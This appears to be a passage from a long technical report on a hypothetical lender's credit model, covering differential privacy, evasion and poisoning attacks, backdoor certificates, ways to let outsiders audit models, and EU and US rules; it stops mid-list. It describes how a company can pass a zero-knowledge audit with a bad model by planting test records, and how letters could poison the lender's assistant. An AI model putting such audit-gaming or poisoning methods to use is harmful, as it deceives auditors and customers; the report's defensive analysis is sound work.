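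### Whether private training makes a model easier to fool

DP-SGD leaves small random errors in a model's parameters, and an attacker can exploit them all at once. Suppose the lender's scorecard has thirty fields that don't affect risk, each measured in standard deviations. Their weights should be zero, but training noise gives them random values with a standard deviation of 0.1. For an honest applicant, the thirty errors partly cancel and shift her log-odds of repayment by about 0.55. An attacker who could move every field by one standard deviation in the helpful direction would shift them by about 2.4. If he could change only five of these fields, the shift would be about 0.4, so the limits on what applicants can change also limit the damage from the noise.

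Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse this effect in small neural networks. Their theorem, from March 2026, puts an upper limit on the loss under attack:

$$L_{\text{attack}} \le \bar{L}_{\text{clean}} + O\left(\left[\frac{TC}{m} + \frac{\sqrt{Td}\,\sigma_n}{m} + \sqrt{d}\,\sigma_0\right]\bar\zeta\, d^{\,1-1/p}\right)$$

Here $\bar{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is a limit on the loss without an attack, $T$ is the number of training steps, $C$ is the clipping norm, $m$ is the number of neurons per class, and $d$ is the number of values in each part of an input. $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise added at each step, and $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the starting parameters. $\bar\zeta$ is the attacker's budget, and $p$ depends on how one measures distance. The middle term in the brackets comes from the privacy noise.

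The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each input has two parts, one with a clean signal and one with pure noise, and the signals for different groups don't overlap. The signal has to be much stronger than both kinds of noise, each batch has to contain at least a fixed share of the dataset, the learning rate has to be small, and the model can't predict any case perfectly.

Even under these assumptions, a higher upper limit doesn't prove that the actual loss is higher. The term $TC/m$ would also grow during training without noise. Xu and Chen's experiments on real images don't settle the question either. At ε = 3, their private model classified 58% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 3% of attacked ones, but they don't report an ordinary model's results on that test for comparison. Ordinary models can fail just as badly. Li and colleagues' ordinary model scored 0% under a larger attack budget.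 Xu and Chen's experiment on a small artificial dataset is better evidence because they varied the noise, and more noise raised the loss under attack for some groups.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) compares differentially private and ordinary models on images of handwritten digits. With one network design, a gradient attack fooled the private models more easily than the ordinary one at every privacy setting. With another, some private models did as well as the ordinary one or better when the noise was moderate and the clipping norm was small.

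Some privacy settings made the model look safer than it was. With a lot of noise and a clipping norm of 10, the gradient attack stopped improving after about ten steps and never succeeded on every image. Boenisch and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which the model's gradients become useless to the attacker but other attacks can still fool it easily. The lender can test for this by checking that more attack steps and a larger budget each increase the attack's success, that an unlimited budget fools the model every time, and that a gradient attack beats one that sees only the model's decisions.

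Cresswell cites Boenisch and colleagues as finding that membership inference succeeded 19% of the time with ordinary training and 95% of the time with DP-SGD. This appears to be a mistake, and the figures, if correct, are success rates for evasion. Boenisch and colleagues attacked their models with adversarial examples and list no experiments with membership attacks. A 19% success rate would also be odd for membership inference, because guessing scores about 50% when a test has equal numbers of members and non-members.

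They also found that adversarial examples made for ordinary models fooled private models more often than examples made for private models fooled ordinary ones. A competitor could therefore train an ordinary copy of the lender's private model and use it to find inputs that fool the original.

### Private models that resist attacks

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that poor settings explain much of the weakness found in earlier work. They took models pre-trained on public images, trained them on CIFAR-10, and attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. All the private models in this table have the same privacy guarantee, ε = 2.

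| Model | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| Private | 1/8 | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| Private | 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary | 1/16 | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary | 1/2 | 94.6% | 55.9% |

The best private model was slightly more robust than the best ordinary one but about five points less accurate on clean images. A lender that tuned the private model only for clean accuracy would choose the last private row, gaining three points of accuracy on clean data but losing 54 under attack.

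In Bu and Zhang's theory, the robustness comes from clipping. In ordinary training, the class that is harder to predict has larger gradients and so has more influence on the decision boundary. A small clipping norm makes all the gradients the same length, which gives the two classes equal influence, and the boundary can settle where small changes to the input do less damage. Their proof covers a linear model that learns only its constant term. The argument about clipping leaves out the noise, so it doesn't contradict Xu and Chen's analysis, in which the noise causes the harm.

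The results in the table have two weaknesses as evidence for a lender. A gradient attack alone can't rule out gradient masking, and the public images used for pre-training may have resembled the private ones unusually closely. When Xu and Chen rotated the private images to make them less similar to the public ones, the accuracy of a privately fine-tuned network fell from 91% with no rotation to 37% at 67.5 degrees. A lender that pre-trains on a public set of peer-to-peer loans and then fine-tunes on small-business loans could lose much of the benefit.

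Two of the three studies support a small clipping norm. Boenisch and colleagues found that extra noise weakened robustness most when the norm was large, and Bu and Zhang recommend a small norm. Xu and Chen's theorem doesn't show which size is better, because a larger norm raises the part of their limit due to the attack but lowers the part for clean records. The lender should start with a small norm and use public loan data to choose the learning rate, based on accuracy both under attack and on clean records.

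### How differential privacy limits poisoning

A limit on how much one record can change the model also limits what someone can achieve by planting records. As in the calculation for the lender's five divers, changing $k$ records can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ when δ = 0. With ε = 0.5 and $k$ = 4, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. If 1% of training runs would produce a model that approves a certain fraudster without any planted records, four planted records can raise that to at most 7.4%. But the fraud ring in the lender's threat model can plant 50 repaid loans, which raises the factor to about 70 billion, too large for the guarantee to be useful. To keep the factor at 7.4 against 50 planted records, the lender would need an ε of 0.04.

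*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) turns such limits into certificates for individual decisions. The certificate applies to the majority vote of many models, each trained separately with random noise. A simplified version for the lender has four steps.

1. Train 1,000 private models on the same records and count how many decline the application.
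2. Compute a cautious high estimate of the share that would approve it.
3. Multiply that share by $e^{k\varepsilon}$, the most that $k$ planted records could raise it.
4. If the result is below 50%, no choice of $k$ records can turn the majority's decline into an approval.

For $k$ = 4 and ε = 0.5, the share of models that approve must be below 6.8%. If all 1,000 models decline, the lender can be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.3%. That is low enough to certify the decision against ten planted records at the same ε. Certifying it against 50 planted records would require an ε of about 0.1.

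The paper's method gives better limits than this because it uses the smallest δ for every value of ε, instead of one pair of numbers, and analyses added and removed records separately. It also corrects an earlier method that hadn't allowed for several planted records affecting the same training step. It still requires training many models, and the researchers say that the guarantees can reduce accuracy. If the lender based live decisions on a vote of 1,000 models, those decisions would no longer have the guarantee of a single private model, because each model uses some privacy budget.

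The paper also covers a method that needs no noise in training. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the records into separate groups, much as TabPATE does with its teachers, and trains one model on each. A planted record can change only one group's vote, so a decision is safe from $R$ changes if the winner leads by more than $2R$ votes. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 groups, so even a unanimous vote is safe from at most 49 changes, or about 0.1% of the 50,000 training images.

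The ring's 50 loans are 0.5% of the lender's records. To certify a decision against them, the lender would need at least 101 groups of about 99 customers, each with around ten defaulters. With 101 groups, every model would have to give the same result, and models trained on so few defaulters would rarely do so. The lender can more easily limit how many records the ring can plant, for instance by investigating any employer whose name suddenly appears on dozens of small loans.

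The same framework handles backdoors, where the attacker changes both the training data and the live input. It adds random noise to each live application and combines the limits for training data and live input. This works against an attacker who can reach a few records, but the lender's data vendor supplies the arrears field for every applicant. A certificate for a few dozen records doesn't cover changes to that whole field, so the lender should compare samples of the vendor's data with another source.

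### How poisoning exposes other people

Poisoning can also make membership inference easier. Suppose an attacker plants four records that match the diver's but end in default. A decision tree may put them in a leaf of their own. If the diver's real record is in the training data, it joins them, and the leaf's repayment rate is 20% instead of zero. Without the planted records, she might share a leaf with twenty other borrowers, eighteen of whom repaid, and her repayment would raise the rate only from 90% to 90.5%.

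The false copies that Wahdany and colleagues planted in the German Credit data worked in much the same way. A membership test on clean data can therefore understate the risk. The lender should repeat its test with planted records, matching the number of records and the fields that the ring or the data vendor could control.

Differential privacy is one case where privacy protection and resistance to manipulation support each other. Its guarantee holds for every possible dataset, including one in which an attacker wrote every record except the target's. The limit on membership inference therefore stays the same however many records the attacker plants. Measures against overfitting offer no such guarantee, even if they do well in a test on clean data.

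The customer-service assistant needs the same care, because letters from anyone who writes to the lender may be used to train it. A fraud ring could send letters that imitate a real customer's but change one detail. The lender can exclude letters from unverified senders from fine-tuning and apply differential privacy to each customer's remaining letters as a group.

### Training for both at once

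Adversarial training creates extra versions of each record, which seems to call for extra noise. It doesn't if the lender treats all the versions as one contribution. As *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) explains, DP-SGD clips each record's gradient before averaging, and this is what limits the record's influence. The lender can do the clipping after it has combined the versions:

$$\tilde g_i = \operatorname{clip}_C\left(\frac{1}{a+1}\sum_{j=0}^{a} \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t; x_i^{(j)}, y_i)\right)$$

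Here $x_i^{(0)}$ is the customer's real record, and the other $a$ versions come from attacking it with the current parameters $\theta_t$. Private steps produced those parameters, so the versions depend on other customers' data only through parameters that the guarantee already covers. Adding or removing the customer still changes the total by at most $C$, and the privacy guarantee is the same as without adversarial training.

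Applicant C, who earns £20,000 and defaults, shows what happens if the lender gets this wrong. With the two-field scorecard and a clipping norm of 1, her gradients for the income weight, the missed-payments weight and the constant are as follows.

| Version | Gradient | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Real record | (1.10, 0.55, 0.55) | 1.35 |
| Income overstated by £7,000 | (1.71, 0.63, 0.63) | 1.93 |
| Average of the two, clipped once | (0.86, 0.36, 0.36) | 1.00 |
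| Each clipped separately, then added | (1.70, 0.74, 0.74) | 2.00 |

In the last row she contributes twice as much as the noise was meant to hide, as if the lender had halved the noise multiplier. Several other common practices also break the guarantee:

- The lender adds the altered copies to the training table as separate records. One customer then has several chances to enter each batch.
- It makes the copies by attacking an ordinary model trained on the same customers. That model carries information about everyone else into each copy.
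- The attack program borrows values from other customers, such as the employers of people who repaid.
- The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each record by the values of the others in its batch.
- The lender sets the perturbation budget from the true spread of its customers' incomes, or picks the final model by its results on their records, and doesn't count either in ε.

*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) instead adds noise to a batch of records first and computes the altered copies from the noisy batch. This step uses its own share of the privacy budget, but the method can then make any number of copies without using more, because it doesn't read the real records again. The lender would probably prefer to clip once, since noisy records may no longer satisfy its rules for valid applications.

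If the lender implements combined training correctly, the limit on membership inference also applies to the hardened model, even when the attacker queries altered copies of records. But training takes more computation. Calculating a separate gradient for each record is already the slowest part of DP-SGD, and a ten-step attack adds ten more gradient calculations per record. The extra computation hardly matters for a scorecard but could make training the assistant impractical.

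Accuracy is the bigger concern. In Li and colleagues' experiments, PGD training alone lowered clean accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 19 on CIFAR-100. With private training alone, Xu and Chen's CIFAR-10 network reached 58% accuracy, while Bu and Zhang's pre-trained models reached about 90%. None of these figures is for the two methods combined, which would probably reduce accuracy more than either alone. Altered copies of training examples have higher training loss and therefore larger gradients, so clipping discards more of what the model could learn from them. A scorecard with thirty weights may lose much less accuracy than an image network, because the noise affects fewer parameters.

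The lender should therefore try private training with a small clipping norm first, run the evasion test, and add adversarial training only if the model still fails.

| What the lender finds | What to do first | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes the membership test but fails the evasion test | Verify the fields behind the successful attacks. If that isn't enough, use adversarial training with feasible changes only, and compare AWP with PGD training. | Membership for all customers, including those who were safe before, with altered copies among the queries |
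| It fails the membership test but passes the evasion test | Reduce overfitting. If the model still fails, use DP-SGD with a small clipping norm and an ε of about 2.3 or less. | Evasion, with a gradient attack and one that sees only decisions; accuracy by group |
| It fails both | Move to a smaller model, train it privately and verify stated income. Add adversarial training, clipped once per customer, if evasion still succeeds. | Both tests, a privacy audit of the program, and accuracy on clean records |
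| A fraud ring could plant up to 50 loans | Look for clusters of new borrowers with the same employer, and hold their records back from retraining. Don't rely on ε = 0.5 or higher. | Decisions on the ring's likely applications, and membership, both with 50 planted records |
| The data vendor could alter a field for everyone | Compare samples with a second source before each retraining and during live use. | Decisions with the vendor's field altered or missing |
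| It passes both | Leave the training method alone. | Both tests after the next retraining |

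## Letting outsiders test the model without showing them the data

So far the lender has tested its own model and judged the results itself. A supervisor, or a bank that wants to buy the lender's loans, may want an outsider to check those results. If the lender handed over its files, the outsider would also hold the records of 10,000 people and a full copy of the model. Five other arrangements would reveal less to the outsider.

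| Arrangement | What the tester learns | What stays hidden | Whom the parties must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised work in a secure room | Almost everything while inside, but only approved results leave | Records and model, from everyone outside | The tester's staff and the person who checks the results | Skilled staff time |
| Hardware enclave | The output of an agreed program | Records and model | The chip's manufacturer | Setting it up; the computing is cheap |
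| Encrypted or secret-shared computation | The output of an agreed computation | Records and model | With secret sharing, two operators who must not collude | Slow computing, heavy data traffic |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a claim about one fixed model is true | The parameters and, if the lender wishes, the records | Whoever supplied the test records | Computing time and specialist engineering |
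| Synthetic test data | How the model treats invented applicants | Real records, unless the synthetic ones give them away | Whoever made the data | Low |

### A secure room with checks on what leaves

A trusted research environment is a secure computer system where approved researchers analyse confidential records, such as patients' files, and can take out only results that a checker has cleared. A checker can see whether a cell in a table of averages describes only two people, but a trained model is much harder to inspect. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that these environments had no mature process for deciding whether to release a trained model.

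SACRO-ML, a set of free tools, fills part of this gap. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) introduced it under the name AI-SDC. The tools check for risky settings before training, attack the finished model and write a report for the checker. One of the tests assumes the worst case, where the attacker already has the model's answers for real members and non-members of the training set.

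Preen and Smith used SACRO-ML to run the likelihood-ratio attack with 64 shadow models, and looked for a warning sign that takes less computing. They found one in a layer's stable rank,

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_2^2}$$

where the numerator adds up the squares of all the weights in the layer, and the denominator is the square of the most that the layer can stretch an input. Networks with a higher stable rank tended to leak more, and this link was stronger than the one between leakage and overfitting. A tester can compute the figure from the parameters alone, without seeing a single record. But it can't show which people a model exposes, and the evidence comes from simple neural networks.

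The room's main drawback is that it requires expertise. According to Felix Ritchie, a specialist in data confidentiality, checking machine-learning models for disclosure is still very much a specialist activity. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers 28 recommendations, each assigned to a named role, and sorts projects into tiers by the likelihood of an attack and the harm it would do. The lender could use these tiers to decide how much checking each result needs.

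### Enclaves and encrypted computation

A hardware enclave is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. Testing a model inside an enclave takes four steps.

1. The lender and the tester agree on a test program and compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The lender loads the program. The chip computes the hash again and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is the attestation.
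3. The tester checks the signature and the hash, and the lender sends in its model and records through an encrypted channel.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed totals.

*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) compares enclaves with zero-knowledge proofs for US bank supervision. Enclaves run at nearly full speed, so one could handle a membership test with 256 shadow models. But the tester has to trust the manufacturer, and attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt have defeated Intel's SGX enclaves.

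Secret sharing avoids relying on a chip by splitting each number between two servers run by different organisations. To share a 1, meaning that a customer defaulted, the lender sends a random number such as 637 to one server and 364 to the other. These add up to 1,001, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,000. Each server adds up its shares for several hundred customers, and combining the two totals gives the number of defaults without revealing any individual customer's outcome. To multiply two secret numbers, the servers have to exchange messages, and the comparisons at each branch of a decision tree require many such exchanges. If the two operators pool their shares, they can recover all the secret numbers.

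Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The tester encrypts applications, the lender's computer scores them without decrypting them, and only the tester can read the answers. Because the lender never sees the applications, the tester can reuse them. The lender should return only decisions, because exact probabilities for 31 suitable applicants would reveal the whole scorecard. Basic versions of both methods don't check that the computers follow the agreed steps, so a lender could substitute a better model without being detected.

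### Proving a score

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the order of steps an audit needs. In this version for the lender, the test records are also secret.

1. The lender commits to its model by publishing a short code computed from the parameters and a random number. Nobody can work back to the parameters, and the lender can't find other parameters that match the code.
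2. It commits in the same way to 4,000 loans that the model didn't train on.
3. The tester picks 2,000 of those loans at random.
4. The lender runs the model on them and computes a proof that it knows a model and records matching the codes, and that this model's error rate on the chosen loans is below the agreed limit.
5. The tester's computer checks the proof. The tester learns only whether the model passed.

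To make the proof, the lender rewrites the model's calculations in whole numbers. Applicant C's log-odds, 0.5 × 2 − 1.2 × 1 + 0.4, become 100 − 120 + 40 = 20 hundredths. The lender then encodes all the calculations as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so checking one random point out of an astronomical number will almost certainly expose a false step. The numbers wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) warn in *ZKBoost* that a cheat can exploit this to pass off a false result unless the proof also checks that every number stays in range.

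Luck and colleagues also calculate how many records the tester needs. Suppose the lender claims an error rate of at most $t$, and the tester accepts a measured rate of up to $t + \delta$. An honest lender then fails, and a model with a true error rate above $t + 2\delta$ passes, each with a probability of at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 records and δ = 0.02, this is below 0.1%. With 2,000 records, δ has to be about 0.044, so a claimed error rate of 10% shows only that the true rate is probably below 18.7%. Few borrowers default, so the tester should also ask for a separate error rate among defaulters, but the sample would contain only about 200 of them.

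### Proving times in 2026

Uddin and colleagues proved a fairness measure for a small credit model on 32,768 real US mortgage applications. They split the applications into 32 batches. Each proof took less than four seconds, and all 32 took about two minutes. Proving how well the predicted probabilities matched outcomes took about 14.7 seconds per batch. They didn't test the full protocol, because they chose the sample with a fixed, published string and had not built a separate commitment to the parameters. Their software also couldn't handle boosted trees. Melissaris and colleagues can prove that a boosted-tree model built with XGBoost came from running the stated training method on committed records, and they tested this on credit-default data.

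Proving a language model's computation is much harder. *zkComposer* (2026) measured zkGPT, a proof system from 2025, on a machine with 192 processor cores. Generating 64 tokens took 0.095 seconds, and proving them took 147.7 seconds, about 1,600 times as long. The times in the table below come from *Jolt Atlas* (2026), *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The hardware and the length of text differ, so the times aren't directly comparable.

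| Source | Model | Test | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jolt Atlas* | Toy language model, 0.25 million parameters | One run on a laptop | 14 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small, 124 million | 16 tokens, ordinary processors | 104 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama 2, 7 billion | One run, using an earlier system called zkLLM | 388 seconds |
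| Liang and colleagues | Four models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 512 tokens, one graphics processor | 41 to 59 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 512 tokens, one graphics processor | 131 seconds |

Liang and colleagues timed separate parts of the calculation on artificial numbers and added up the times, but didn't time a complete proof. Their design can prove the model's loss on a text the tester chooses after the commitment, so it would suit the lender's assistant. A worried customer could give the tester her own letter and learn how well the assistant predicts it. As in the extraction test, the tester would need letters that weren't in the assistant's training data for comparison.

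*Sable* (2026) reports about 0.02 seconds per token for a 32-billion-parameter model, but its proofs don't hide the parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves time by proving only a sample of layers, and reports one run on a 70-billion-parameter model. If a tester samples 8 of 80 layers, a change to one layer goes undetected nine times out of ten. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that proofs for the largest models still need research. None of the four vendors it examined sells such proofs.

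### What a valid proof can miss

Luck and colleagues showed how a company can pass an audit with a bad model and a valid proof if it sees the test records before it commits. The company adds each test record to its training data with the correct outcome, along with slightly altered copies that have the wrong outcome. A decision tree trained on this data gives the right answer for the test records and the wrong one for almost all similar records. In one experiment, a model was more than 99% accurate on the test records and less than 30% accurate on new ones. Proving that the company trained the tree correctly doesn't prevent this, because only the data are false. Six of the nine published audit methods they examined were at least partly vulnerable, several because they didn't rule out public test data.

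A similar trick defeats proofs of differentially private training. The company includes twenty copies of one person's record and then runs DP-SGD correctly. The proof is valid, but the copies weaken that person's guarantee just as twenty letters did for the lender's customer. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their record, so that the company could prove it used each signature once, but nobody has yet shown how to do this efficiently. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the committed data are genuine. To check this, the lender's tester can compare a sample of the committed loans with a credit bureau's records.

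Whatever method the tester uses, a score doesn't show that the lender makes its decisions with the tested model. The lender could commit to a careful model and deploy a cheaper one, or keep the model and change the approval cutoff. Luck and colleagues describe a remedy in which every decision comes with a proof that the committed model produced it. That may be practical for a scorecard, but not for an assistant whose proofs take minutes to generate. An enclave can also tie decisions to the committed model by signing each one together with the model's hash.

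### Synthetic applicants

The lender can train a generator on its records and give the tester an artificial table with similar patterns. The tester can use it to check that the test program runs and that the lender's system rejects invalid applications, and to measure how often a higher stated income turns a decline into an approval. But synthetic applicants never repay or default, so the tester can't know which declines were correct. The table also contains none of the real records used to train the default model, so the tester can't use it for a membership test of that model.

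Synthetic records can also reveal real people. *MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on synthetic tables, based on the assumption that a person's record is easier to predict from the table if the generator memorised it. An attacker would take three steps to find out whether the diver was in the original data.

1. Train a set of small models on the synthetic table, each predicting one column from the others.
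2. Hide one field of her record at a time, predict it and note the error.
3. Feed the errors to a classifier trained on tables from the attacker's own generators, whose members he knows.

German and colleagues tested three generators, using 25 tables from each to build the attack and five to test it. At a false-positive rate of 10%, where guessing would find 10% of members, the attack found 20.4%, 15.0% and 22.0%. They report results from the best of several settings, apparently chosen by performance on the test tables, but the attack also found 20.0% in a competition with hidden test data. They describe the attack as independent of the type of generator, but they assume that the attacker knows the generator's design and has similar real records.

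If a tenth of the people on a list were the lender's customers, only about 18% of the names this attack picked out would be right, so the leak is real but weak. German and colleagues give no figure for the attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rate used in the lender's limit.

*Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attacks on nine generators and 57 datasets, with five runs of each combination. The attacker had only the synthetic table and a sample of records from similar real people. The most successful attack takes the records closest to a person's own and compares how many are synthetic with how many come from the real sample. It had the highest AUC in only 16.2% of cases. On tables from one generator, many of the attacks disagreed on 20% to 40% of the people.

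Combining the attacks worked better. A randomly chosen combination had a higher AUC than a randomly chosen single attack on 90.6% of the synthetic tables. One of the three combinations had an advantage because its weights came from the same experiments, but the other two, a plain average and a majority vote, also had better average ranks than any individual attack. These rankings show that a lender that checks its synthetic table with only one attack could easily miss a leak, though they don't measure how many people each attack exposed.

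### How test results leak

Suppose the tester learns that the default-prediction model is right about 1,702 of 2,000 customers and, with the diver left out, about 1,701 of 1,999. The model was therefore right about her, so anyone who knows that it predicted repayment now knows that she repaid. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) says earlier automated checks, which applied fixed rules, couldn't deal with this kind of comparison. Giving only pass-or-fail answers slows the attack but doesn't prevent it, since ten questions about whether accuracy is above a well-chosen limit are enough to work out the score to within 0.1 percentage points.

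Repeated scoring also undermines the test. A lender that submits many versions of its model can keep the one that happens to do best on the tester's records, even if that version does no better on new applicants. Luck and colleagues therefore want fresh records for each audit.

Adding random noise to each score protects the people in the test data. One person can change the number of correct predictions by at most one, so Laplace noise with scale $1/\varepsilon$ gives each score a differential privacy guarantee of ε. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$ people.

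| ε per score | Noise, in people | Noise in accuracy on 2,000 people | Total ε for 20 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.14 points | 10 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.7 points | 2 |

An allowance of 20 scores at ε = 0.1 would suit the lender. An accuracy of 85% measured on 2,000 people already has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the added noise does little harm. For a group of 40 self-employed customers, however, the noise amounts to 35 points, so the tester would have to use more of the allowance on that group or do without its score. The program should also store each answer and return it if someone repeats the question, because averaging many fresh answers would remove the noise.

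A report that includes the applications that fooled the model discloses customers' records. The tester can instead describe a pattern, such as self-employed applicants with one missed payment who overstated their income by up to 20%, and illustrate it with an invented applicant on whom the same attack works. An explanation of the model's decisions that lists the most similar past customers also discloses their records, and one that gives exact weights helps a competitor copy the model.

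### The lender's agreement with its tester

For its external test, the lender should bring the tester into its own secure room. Leakage tests need shadow models and evasion tests need many rounds of attack and adjustment, which are both hard to fit into a proof. Liang and colleagues cite a figure of 100 hours for an earlier system to prove that a model with only 41,000 parameters was trained with differential privacy. An enclave is the better choice if the tester also works for competitors. The tester can also test the assistant in the secure room, planting invented letters as in a privacy audit. Synthetic applicants are useful for rehearsing the test.

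A supervisor may have legal powers to see more, but an agreement with a private tester might contain these clauses.

1. Version. Before the tester draws a sample, the lender hands over hashes of the model, the code that prepares its inputs, the cutoff and the table of records.
2. Sample. The tester draws the records at random and compares 100 of them with a credit bureau's files.
3. People. Two named testers work on the lender's machines, without phones or an internet connection.
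4. Methods. The tester chooses the attacks, and the lender doesn't see the altered applications until the test is over.
5. Results. The tester may take out 20 noisy scores. Someone who didn't build the model approves everything that leaves the room.
6. Failure cases. The report describes only patterns that cover at least ten people, with invented examples.
7. Deletion. The lender deletes all shadow models within 30 days, because they can leak the same records as the original.
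8. Live model. Each month the tester obtains 200 recent decisions from a comparison site and has the committed model score the same applications in the secure room. If the live model decides 2% of cases differently, this check has a 98% chance of finding at least one.
9. Expiry. The result lapses when the lender retrains the model, changes its data supplier or moves the cutoff.
10. Disclosure. The lender has 30 days to fix a failure, after which the tester may report it to the client whether or not the lender agrees.

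## What data protection law and financial supervisors ask of model testing

The lender chose its own limits for evasion, membership inference and copying, and the law leaves most of those choices to the lender. European Union law names the main attacks on models and requires protection against them, while the US guidance on loan-default models doesn't mention attackers. None of the main rules in the EU, the US, the UK or Singapore sets a pass mark for any of the lender's tests.

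### When a model counts as personal data

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and of the UK's version, requires organisations to keep personal data secure and, where appropriate, to test regularly whether their security measures work. This plainly covers the lender's table of loan records, but it covers the model file only if the model itself contains personal data.

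In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chances of extracting people's data from it directly and of obtaining that data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. Authorities have to consider every means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

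The opinion also lists evidence that an authority can examine, including how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether training used a method such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion and attempts to make it repeat training text. A model open to the public may need tougher tests than one that only employees can use.

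"Insignificant" has no numerical definition. Suppose the default model only just meets the lender's own limit, so an attack identifies 1% of members and wrongly names 0.1% of outsiders. On a list of 100,000 people that includes all 10,000 customers, the attack would name 100 customers and 90 others, so it would be right about just over half the people it named. The fact that someone borrowed from this lender is personal data, and two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether the risk of revealing it is insignificant. The assistant is easier to judge because a model that completes a customer's letter for a stranger clearly isn't anonymous.

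If the model isn't anonymous, the lender has to protect the model file as it protects the records. A contractor who takes a copy causes a personal data breach, which the lender must normally report to the authority within 72 hours of learning of it. A customer's request for erasure may also extend to the model.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that data with names replaced by codes aren't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. That depends on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the people. Although the case wasn't about AI models, by the same reasoning a model file could be personal data for a competitor whose similar records let it identify people, but not for a buyer with no way to identify anyone.

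The lender in this example works in pounds, so it would answer first to the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. The office's guidance on AI and data protection also treats membership inference and model inversion as risks organisations should assess.

### The EU's rules on manipulation and resilience

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the most explicit rule on manipulated inputs. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this must include measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and "confidentiality attacks". The Act doesn't define the last term, but membership inference and data extraction fit its ordinary meaning. Article 15 also covers accidental errors and faults, for which it suggests backup or fail-safe plans.

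Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds that they define in advance. The lender's written limit, that no more than 1 in 100 correct declines may become approvals, is one such threshold. Under the Act, another lender could choose 1 in 10 and argue that it suits the system's purpose.

Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance are high-risk under the Act. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank may therefore have to show that its credit model resists manipulation without having to show the same for its fraud model, although the same fraud ring may attack both. It is also unsettled whether a simple logistic scorecard counts as an AI system.

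Article 15 does not clearly cover applicants who lie. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, but an applicant who overstates her income is authorised to fill in the form. The separate reference to inputs designed to cause mistakes probably covers her, so a lender would be unwise to exclude such applicants from its tests just because they are authorised to apply.

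The duties for credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027. The European Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards meant to explain how to show compliance weren't ready. A provider that breaches the duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

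Banks have had a separate testing duty since 17 January 2025 under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). They must test the computer systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Banks selected by their supervisor must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years, in which specialists imitate real attackers against live systems. The specialists could try to get a false payment past the fraud model. But DORA doesn't specifically require attacks on models, so a team that breaks in through a stolen password may never test the model.

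### SR 26-2 in the United States

The main US text on credit models is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with two other federal bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, which had applied since 2011. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, which are far larger than the lender. It covers statistical models and most AI models but excludes generative models and agentic ones, which can take actions such as making payments. At a large bank, it would cover the default model but not the assistant.

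Validation under SR 26-2 has three components.

- Conceptual soundness: experts examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data.
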